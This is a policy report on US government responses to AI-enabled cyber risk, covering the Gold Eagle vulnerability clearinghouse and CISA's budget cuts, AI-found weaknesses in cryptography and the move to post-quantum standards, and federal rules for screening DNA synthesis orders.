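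## The US cyber security agency and the new AI security bodies

In the United States, CISA has mostly had the job of deciding which of the thousands of unrepaired software flaws matter most and warning the people who use the software. In 2021, after attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool inside many commercial products, CISA worked with companies for months to find and fix the affected software. CISA does not lead either of the two bodies the White House created in 2026 to deal with the security risks of AI, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle and a task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

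### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind the clearinghouse on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns ordinary cyber defence. If AI did not exist, four of its eleven duties would still make sense as written, three would partly survive, and four would disappear. In the table, the NSA is the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, and the OMB is the White House budget office.

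| Clause | Duty | Who holds it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Prioritise the defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | General |
| 2(b) | Prioritise the defence of the military's own systems | Secretary of War | General |
| 2(c)(i) | Issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems | CISA | General |
| 2(c)(ii) | Set up or expand services that improve AI-enabled defensive tools | CISA | AI-specific |
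| 2(c)(iii) | Help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get security tools, including some frontier models | CISA | Mixed |
| 2(d) | Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury, consulting CISA, the NSA and the national cyber director | Mixed |
| 2(e) | Look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | OMB, with CISA and the national cyber director | AI-specific |
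| 2(f) | Expand the hiring of cyber security specialists | Office of Personnel Management | General |
| 3(a) | Develop classified tests of models' hacking ability | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | AI-specific |
| 3(b) | Design a voluntary scheme for early access to models | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | AI-specific |
| 4 | Prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General | Mixed |

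The general duties in clauses 2(a) and 2(b) require "appropriate and expeditious action" within 30 days but set no target, so it would be hard to show that anyone had failed to comply. The order also provides no money of its own, because section 5 makes everything depend on what Congress provides. Any spillover to general security therefore comes mainly through deadlines and political attention.

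The clearinghouse is a mixed case because the order calls it an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" but gives it the job of coordinating the scanning and repair of software vulnerabilities, however people find them. The criminal clause is also mixed because it gives higher priority to cases in which the attacker used AI, but the three statutes it names cover identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, and a prosecutor has to prove the same things with or without AI.

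Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told a conference in June that readers would find the agency "all over that executive order", according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. CISA does lead three of the order's duties and shares the lead on two more, but Treasury leads the clearinghouse, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A late draft gave CISA a coordinating role, which Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) described as a shift from its central role in identifying and warning about exploitable flaws.

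Treasury normally looks after the security of banks. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, from Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices, links Treasury's wider role to its Secretary, Scott Bessent, who met the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. The order gives NIST a much smaller role, requiring the other agencies only to consult it, although its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests advanced models under agreements with developers. The White House passed over both an existing AI body and a general one, so influence inside the administration probably explains the choice better than any principle about whether AI needs its own institutions.

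Section 3(c) rules out reading the early-access scheme as a licensing requirement. But Horizon reports that later in June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* adds that the administration forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos offline that month and relented weeks later. Developers will presumably consider this when deciding how much to share.

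CISA has carried out at least part of its general duty. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that after the order CISA issued a directive encouraging civilian agencies to prioritize repairs by demonstrable risk and whether attackers can exploit the flaws, instead of treating all flaws equally. The directive is carry-over because it applies to every flaw in a federal system, regardless of who found it.

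### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The government launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Treasury manages it with help from CISA and the Department of War, and companies and open-source groups take part voluntarily. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the government did not name these participants, though Anthropic was likely one of them.

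A company that uses AI to find a flaw can report it to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which checks whether the flaw is real and whether somebody has already reported it. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes. The clearinghouse passes the results to software makers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies. This could spare maintainers duplicate reports like those the PHP team received.

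Gold Eagle cannot order repairs, and as of July the government had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. One of those programmes already did similar work by letting researchers report flaws through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), which Carnegie Mellon University hosts and CISA sponsors, as CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* explains. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that officials announced a new platform with the same full name, abbreviated to VINTS.

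The relationship became clearer in August, when CISA and Treasury released the Gold Eagle software. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes it as a tool for screening and organising reports. It works inside VINCE, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, and CISA tells people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE directly. Gold Eagle is partly a relabelling, because the channel to software makers is the old one, but the software for checking AI-generated reports in bulk seems to be new.

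Gold Eagle also depends on a technology-general law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares the acronym CISA with the agency, protects companies from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory action when they share information about cyber threats. In July a senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law, according to The Record. The law was due to expire on 30 September. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-November the expiry date had moved to December.

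Companies may hesitate to report flaws even with the law in force. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that do, which matters most when no fix exists yet. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, was more positive because small operators, such as town governments, often cannot find these flaws themselves. Experts cited in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

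It is hard to tell what Gold Eagle had achieved by December. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) said in July that the initiative was already receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no numbers. There appears to be no public count of the reports it has handled or the patches that followed. The government has to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, but totals would be of little use to an attacker, and Anthropic publishes its own totals.

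### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the White House AI task force on 4 October. Its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). CISA already does similar work with infrastructure organisations. Its field advisers help local governments and utilities improve their defences.

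The announcement did not mention CISA. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force a month later, and that experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. CISA could still be involved through its parent department, Homeland Security, or through private advice from its staff, but an operator deciding whom to call would not know that.

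By mid-November the task force had discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks, according to Constantin. This could easily duplicate CISA's work. In 2022 Congress told the agency to write a rule requiring infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents, whether or not they involve AI. In early 2026 Andersen was still promising an announcement about that rule "in pretty short order", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

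A separate AI channel would also be awkward to use. A water utility whose pumps have stopped usually cannot tell whether a person or an AI agent wrote the attack code, so it would have to guess which channel applied or report twice. Adding a question about AI to the general form would avoid this, provided the general rule is in force.

### CISA's staff and budget

CISA's staff fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during 2025 through layoffs, buyouts and other departures. Many experts left, including some in AI security. The agency never replaced its chief AI officer, according to Axios, and by June it was on its third acting director in about a year and a half. In November 2026 the administration was still looking for a permanent director. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* that the administration also replaced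 the national cyber director, who had helped present Gold Eagle to the press four months earlier.

For the 2027 financial year, the administration asked Congress to cut CISA's budget by a net $386 million and its workforce by 867 positions, to 2,865, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That would still leave more positions than CISA had staff at the end of 2025. Many of the 867 positions were already empty, so the cut would not mean dismissing 867 people, but it would prevent CISA from returning to its old size.

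The request would directly cut some services, including the penetration tests that CISA runs for infrastructure operators. In these tests, CISA's experts try to break into an organisation's systems with permission and then explain how they did it. The administration wanted to cut $19.3 million from this programme, saving about $80,000 for each test dropped. The number of tests would fall by 60 per cent, from roughly 400 to 160. The table shows the reasons given for some of the other cuts.

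| Work | Requested cut | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Posts left vacant by departures | 301 posts | None is "mission-critical" |
| Chemical plant inspections | 223 posts | The programme's legal authority has lapsed |
| Bombing prevention and school safety | 63 posts | The states are responsible |
| Election security | 14 posts | CISA should focus on its core mission |
| Training for partners | $45 million | Other free resources exist |
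| Joint cyber defence programmes | About $29 million | CISA can save money on contracts |
| Sensors on infrastructure operators' networks | 75% | Better technology costs less |

The request also contained increases, such as $66 million for buying tools that monitor federal networks and 137 new posts for critical work.

Other reports give much larger cuts. Axios reports cuts of "as much as" $707 million and 766 full-time employees, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports $700 million. The larger figures may be gross, meaning they leave out increases. But the increases for which Cybersecurity Dive gives amounts total only about $78 million, and the gap is $321 million, so the figures probably also start from different baselines. The staff numbers may differ because budget documents count both posts and full-time equivalents, in which two half-year jobs count as one.

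All these figures are from the president's budget request. Congress sets the budget and often departs from the request, so the figures do not show how much CISA can spend in the financial year that began on 1 October 2026.

In May Andersen told CISA employees that the agency would recruit more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles, according to Axios. *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reported plans to hire hundreds in June. If CISA fills 300 posts and nobody else leaves, it will have replaced less than a third of the staff it lost in 2025. *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (IANS Research, 2026) quotes IANS adviser Lisa Perdelwitz, who doubted whether enough expertise remained to build programmes that work in practice and don't just satisfy the order on paper.

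### Whether AI displaced CISA

The simplest version of the displacement claim cannot be right, because CISA began losing staff in early 2025, more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos. In May 2025 the administration asked to cut the agency's budget by $491 million for the following year and accused it of censorship. A person familiar with the president's thinking told Axios that the president associates CISA with its former director Chris Krebs, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. None of the stated reasons in the table concerns AI. CISA's top AI job was also left empty, which would be unlikely if the government were moving resources from general security to AI.

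CISA's weakness may also be part of the reason AI work went elsewhere. Michael Daniel, White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, told Axios that the agency lacked "the bench strength" to advise policymakers as it normally would. CISA was also not among the first agencies to get access to Mythos. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in June officials were still considering whether the agency should use the model to scan federal networks.

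Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA was already working on a hiring drive in early 2026, before the alarm about Mythos, so carry-over does not clearly explain the rehiring. Concern about AI may still have made the plan larger or easier to approve.

The new AI bodies could still replace CISA in future, support it or duplicate its work. These outcomes would leave different evidence.

| Outcome | What would show it | Evidence by December 2026 |
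|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Posts, money or duties move to a new body and CISA stops the work | Treasury leads the clearinghouse, but there are no reports of CISA posts or money moving there |
| Support | Flaws get repaired faster through CISA's system, or CISA gains staff or tools | Gold Eagle feeds reports into VINCE, but there are no figures on repairs |
| Duplication | Companies report the same thing twice or get conflicting priorities | The task force is discussing attack reports while CISA has its own reporting rule to write |

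Gold Eagle so far appears to support CISA's technical work, while decisions about that work appear to have moved to Treasury and the White House. Comparing how long VINCE reports took to reach a patch before and after August would test whether Gold Eagle supports the technical work. Knowing whether operators still bring problems to CISA would help test whether decisions have moved. One industry source told Axios in May that companies were already finding it harder to know whom to share threat information with, and a new task force could make that worse.

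In 2025 the White House ordered a third AI body, an information-sharing centre for AI security. Officials were still discussing it in February 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Andersen wanted to design it well enough that the industry would not later create "a separate, parallel group". Five months later the government launched Gold Eagle.

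### The case for a separate body

The government's main argument is that AI has sharply increased the number of flaws people find, which a White House official described to CyberScoop and other outlets as a "step function" change. Officials also want to stop companies and agencies from duplicating work on the same flaw. No single department covers everyone affected, since one open-source library may be running in a bank, a power station and a weapons system. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) presents coordination across departments as the administration's general approach to security.

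Speed is another point in favour. Gold Eagle launched six weeks after the order, using existing legal powers and money. That was 12 days past the order's deadline for forming the clearinghouse, but much faster than the identity checks for cloud customers, which remain unfinished. Some experts also questioned how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts, according to Axios, so restoring the agency to its 2024 size might not have been enough.

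These arguments are strongest for the classified model tests, which need people who know how intelligence agencies attack computers, though OpenAI and others would prefer a civilian agency to run even those. The arguments are weaker for coordinating repairs, because CISA already had the reporting platform and the experience of Log4j, and Treasury ended up building on that platform. The government could have given CISA the new software and the lead, with Treasury responsible for banks.

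How much a separate body can add also depends on whether AI changes the attacks themselves or only their number. Daniel told CyberScoop that it may turn out that "phishing is still phishing", or that AI attacks are different enough to need new ways of sharing information. Under the order, CISA should help rural hospitals get access to better tools, possibly including a frontier model. But a hospital without a security team might well find it more useful to have CISA test whether an attacker could get in, and CISA would have far fewer people to do that under the budget request.

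## AI results in cryptography and the move to post-quantum standards

Gold Eagle handles programming mistakes. Encryption can also fail because of a weakness in its mathematics, which affects every program that uses it, however well the program is written. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found such weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Governments had already spent about ten years preparing to replace much of today's encryption because they expected quantum computers to break it.

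### Public-key encryption and quantum computers

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret over a network that anyone can listen to. Each user has a public key and a linked private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. When a customer visits a bank's website, the browser and the server use public-key cryptography to agree on a temporary key, which a faster cipher uses to encrypt the rest of the visit. Key pairs also allow digital signatures. The owner signs a file with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key, as a phone does before it installs an update.

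RSA, one of the two most common forms of public-key cryptography, relies on multiplication being much easier to do than to reverse. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product in a useful amount of time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common form, uses a different one-way calculation and shorter keys.

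In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could reverse both calculations. His method relies on finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can use the remainders from dividing successive powers of 7 by 15, which are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, so the next step is to calculate 7², which is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. For a 600-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a large quantum computer could find it quickly.

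Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break a standard RSA key. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking one would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to less than one million.

Replacing a cryptographic algorithm takes many years, even when experts agree that it is weak. Researchers published the first serious attack on SHA-1, a hash function used in many digital signatures, in 2005. The main browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in 2017, and NIST plans to phase out the remaining uses of SHA-1 by the end of 2030.

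### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the timing problem to three numbers. The switch is already late if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the switch will take, and z is the number of years until the encryption fails.

Suppose a clinic must keep genetic test results secret for 25 years, needs six years to switch to post-quantum encryption, and expects its current encryption to last 15 years. An eavesdropper records the clinic's traffic on the last day before the switch, in year 6. Those results should stay secret until year 31, but the eavesdropper can read them from year 15, so they are exposed for 16 years. Security agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Woollacott (2026) reports in *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* that it was already a leading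 concern for them in September 2026.

The table compares the clinic with a builder whose contract bids are sensitive for only three years. It also shows the effect of shortening z from 15 years to five, as an unexpected discovery might.

| | x | y | z = 15 | z = 5 | z = 5, with y cut to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's genetic results | 25 | 6 | 16 years late | 26 years late | 21 years late |
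| Builder's contract bids | 3 | 6 | 6 years to spare | 4 years late | 1 year to spare |

The discovery eliminates the builder's comfortable margin, but the builder can solve this by switching faster. The clinic was already late before the discovery. Switching faster can still protect its future patients, but not traffic that somebody has already recorded.

A forged signature is useful only while devices still accept the old kind. For signatures, x, the time data must stay secure, is therefore roughly zero, and the switch is late only if y, the time it takes, is greater than z, the time until a quantum computer can break the old signatures. For this reason, planners have usually put encryption first and signatures second. The exception is equipment with a long life. If a car has a signature key built into a chip and stays on the road for 15 years, y is 15 years whatever the manufacturer does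 later.

The formula's weakness is that nobody knows z, which also depends on the attacker. An intelligence agency may be able to break a system years before a criminal gang can.

### The programme that existed before the AI findings

In 2016 NIST asked for designs for post-quantum cryptography, which ordinary phones and laptops can run but a quantum computer should not be able to break. It accepted 69 designs into the first round of a public competition, and cryptographers then spent years attacking one another's designs. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived several rounds, in about an hour on a single processor core.

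NIST published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA hide the secret in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, the public key shows a point slightly off the grid, and an attacker has to work out which grid point it came from.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography. The most important systems must use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants the highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030.

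Adoption is further along than these dates suggest. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists in December that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. Most web servers and browsers now support ML-KEM, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that far fewer systems use the new signatures.

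The share of traffic using post-quantum encryption overstates progress in the migration, because a few companies control the browsers and servers that carry most traffic and can update both ends. A pump controller that sends ten messages a day hardly affects the figure, even if it badly needs replacing.

### The published lattice results

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a better attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at finding attacks, because the world was choosing new algorithms.

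On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices themselves. The main one is a quantum algorithm that exploits the extra structure that makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. With earlier attacks, doubling the size n of each structured block roughly squared the work. The new attack's running time grows roughly as

n^(log n) = 2^((log n)²)

if the number of blocks stays the same. Leaving out the constants, the exponent is 8² = 64 when n is 256 and 9² = 81 when n is 512. It rises by about a quarter where it would previously have doubled.

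That is a striking theoretical result, but the constants make the attack hopeless in practice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers who saw the work two weeks early, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Those versions are designed to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit key, so the older attacks still need much less computation. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also gain strength by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, so the attack's advantage at large n does not apply.

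CIRG expects the attack to improve, perhaps soon, but does not know whether better versions will threaten real systems. It still recommends continuing the switch to post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer could break the old encryption with far fewer resources. The NCSC also told organisations to keep to their timetables, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026).

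### The unpublished weaknesses

Two days later the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with CISA and the national cyber director, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in backing the call.

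Whitehouse said on 3 December that the warning concerned a new and valid discovery about other algorithms, not the lattice papers, as many people had assumed. He said the discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's publication and that he did not expect criminals to be able to use it. NIST (2026) said the same day that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organisations should "aggressively accelerate" their planned switch.

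In the joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses. They said these lie in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed" and do not affect NIST's new standards. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

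### How far AI sped up the switch

| Who | Plan before December 2026 | Position after the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish in several years | Finish in the first half of 2027 |
| NSA, for national security systems | New purchases comply from 1 January 2027 | Operators should speed up at once |
| NIST | End use of the old standards by 2035, under a 2024 draft | Will publish an earlier timetable soon |
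| NCSC | Highest-priority systems switch by the end of 2030 | Same dates |

This is carry-over, because post-quantum encryption protects a payroll system as much as an AI laboratory. The gain is clearest at the two AI companies, which know what they found and have the resources to act on it. For governments, mostly the tone has changed. The NSA might well have pressed operators to hurry even without the AI results, because its call came a month before one of its own deadlines (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

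Still, Whitehouse's tone may matter. A finance director who doubted that a useful quantum computer would ever exist had a reason to postpone the expense. Whitehouse said that such doubt was no longer an appropriate defence and that the deadlines "aren't optional".

### What limits the speed

Before moving to post-quantum standards, an organisation has to find its old encryption. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to look for and remove several encryption methods, but these may be in backup software, door readers and printers as well as web servers. Much of the old encryption came inside suppliers' products, and the customer may have no list of what those products contain.

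Old devices also make the move to post-quantum standards harder. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and a cheap sensor or smart card may not have room for it. Other devices have their keys fixed in hardware. The NSA warns that equipment bought now without post-quantum protection could need expensive replacement later, and the memory shortage makes that replacement even more expensive.

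Many organisations can move only as fast as their suppliers. A hospital cannot change the encryption in an infusion pump by itself, and both ends of a connection have to support the new method before either can drop the old one. The PHP team could repair its flaw in one place, but the post-quantum move requires thousands of manufacturers to make and test their own changes, and few engineers understand cryptography well. CISA has lost staff, which leaves it less able to help the manufacturers.

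Hurrying is also risky. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears an upgrade as large as the Y2K repairs but without the years of planning and testing, which could take down important systems. Discussing the lattice results, Ryan similarly warned that people already using the new standards could lose more by changing keys in a rush and making a mistake.

A faster switch could also delay other security fixes. In 2024 the White House estimated that the federal government's switch, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. Finishing in half the time would double the annual cost even if the total stayed the same. Unless budgets grow, the extra money and engineers would have to come from other work, and the people who can replace encryption are often the ones who patch servers. Organisations could check for delays by comparing how long serious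 flaws stay unpatched before and after December 2026. The switch could also improve security more broadly, since a team that searches every system for old encryption will also find forgotten servers and outdated software.

### Setting priorities without the details

The secrecy makes it hard to decide what to replace first. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, said the models might have found an attack that runs on ordinary computers, a quantum attack that needs a smaller machine, or a better way to correct a quantum computer's errors. Two days later the companies described the weaknesses as mathematical, which makes the last explanation unlikely but does not help choose between the other two.

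Whether the attack needs a quantum computer affects what organisations should do first. If it does, the old plan of protecting long-lived secrets first and leaving most signatures until later still makes sense. If it runs on ordinary computers, an attacker who has it could forge signatures now, and signatures are the part of the switch that has made the least progress. The stopgap in the NSA's guidance, 3,072-bit RSA, would help if only elliptic curves are weak, but it would do little against a good quantum attack on RSA.

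Soghoian collects several attempts to work out the answer from hints. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's list that the discovery may be an ordinary attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", in the cryptographers' sense of the word. Cloudflare's chief executive advised assuming that RSA is affected too. None of this is confirmed, and a hospital would spend its money differently depending on which of the three versions it accepted.

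There is good reason to withhold the methods, because the repair takes years and publishing them after the 90 days usual for a software flaw would be reckless. The case for withholding the names of the algorithms is weaker, though rival laboratories would learn from a name where to search. Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers and allowing them to speak, with NIST speaking for the government because many cryptographers distrust the NSA.

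Some steps are sensible whichever explanation is right. An organisation can make its inventory and build systems that let it swap algorithms without redesigning the product. Cryptographers call this agility, and NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* treats it as part of the migration. An organisation can also use a hybrid, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Many browsers already combine an elliptic curve with ML-KEM. If the secret weakness turns out to be in that curve, ML-KEM still protects the connection, but the user has no second defence if somebody improves the lattice attack. This is one reason CIRG wants NIST to standardise more designs that rely on different mathematics.

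The AI-specific response is to limit what models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. According to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive research and limits on commercial users. As with software flaws, such measures can only provide time for the technology-general response of fixing or replacing vulnerable cryptography.

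Restrictions on research would also make it harder to establish trust in the new standards, because that trust depends on attacks being tried and failing. Some attempts in Anthropic's lattice work failed, including a search for a better attack on unstructured lattices, a less efficient alternative. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. If such research becomes classified, organisations choosing their next encryption may never hear about failed attacks.

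## DNA synthesis screening as part of AI policy

Like the switch to new encryption, the screening of DNA orders began long before governments worried about AI. A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA chemically and ships it. Screening means the company checks the sequence and the customer before filling the order. The check is the same whether the design came from a textbook, a laboratory or an AI system, so screening is technology-general. In the United States, however, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was the first to tie screening to federal research money.

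### How a supplier checks an order

Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of genes from controlled pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an expert reviews the order. Under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009, the expert can accept the order, accept it after more checks on the customer, or reject it. A vaccine laboratory at a well-known university will usually get its DNA after a few questions. If a customer can't explain what the DNA is for, the company should refuse the order and can report it to the FBI.

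Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe synthesis as the main point for intercepting misuse because it turns a digital sequence into physical material. Screening is therefore a useful backstop for AI-specific rules, since the DNA company still sees the order even if the customer used a stolen model or one from a less careful developer.

Screening software is cheap to run, but expert review is expensive. DNA has become much cheaper while expert review has not, so review takes up a growing share of the price, and a company that skips it can undercut its competitors. According to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026), only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising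 it.

### From voluntary guidance to the AI order

In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended tying research funding to the use of suppliers that screen orders. Instead, in October 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published guidance for DNA suppliers, which remained voluntary even for orders from researchers with federal grants. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) cites a 2015 study that found widespread compliance anyway.

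HHS started to review the guidance in 2018, let the work lapse and resumed it in 2020. It published the new version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, on 13 October 2023. The new guidance was still voluntary, but it covered more kinds of genetic material, as well as benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

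Seventeen days later President Biden signed the AI order. It directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework and funding agencies to make compliance a condition of grants. It also directed NIST to develop technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to stress-test the system. OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) that April, announcing that it "helps manage the risks of AI". Many of the framework's requirements came from the HHS guidance, so it was partly a relabelling, but the funding condition was new.

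Federally funded researchers were supposed to start buying only from compliant suppliers on 26 April 2025, but President Trump revoked the AI order three months earlier. Mehta and Hopkins write that this made the framework's status uncertain, and Epstein and colleagues add that neither NIST nor Homeland Security had finished the work the order assigned them.

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the screening framework was due to start, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. ASPR updated its official page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, to say that a new version would follow. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put screening back into AI policy. It recommended requiring all federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen, and enforcing the requirement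 instead of relying on voluntary attestation.

### The policy of November 2026

The replacement U.S. DNA screening policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. The new policy is much stricter about checking whether screening works.

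| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from compliant suppliers | Federally funded researchers | Federally funded life sciences researchers |
| Who confirms that suppliers comply | Suppliers themselves | NIST verifies the screening, and HHS keeps a public list of suppliers |
| How long suppliers keep records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| Benchtop machines | The seller checks the buyer | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
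| Start | Planned for 26 April 2025 | In stages, with full force in October 2027 |

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) advises institutions to start reviewing their DNA purchasing before the deadlines.

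Much now depends on how well NIST tests the screening. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a monthly test, available to suppliers since August 2025. The test contains 1,000 sequences, of which 200 should be flagged, 200 should not, and 600 are ungraded. To pass, a supplier has to catch more than 95 per cent of the sequences that should be flagged and get more than 75 per cent of its graded answers right. A supplier could therefore pass with 301 correct answers out of 400, having missed nine sequences of concern and wrongly flagged 90 harmless ones.

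In July 2026 the median supplier did far better, catching 96.75 per cent of the sequences of concern with an overall accuracy of 97.88 per cent. But the test was optional, and the suppliers that take it are probably better than average. NIST's published benchmark also uses sequences of 200 base pairs, whereas the new policy covers orders from 50 nucleotides. NIST is still preparing a version with shorter sequences.

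Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly, according to a Chinese summary of a report in *Science* (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

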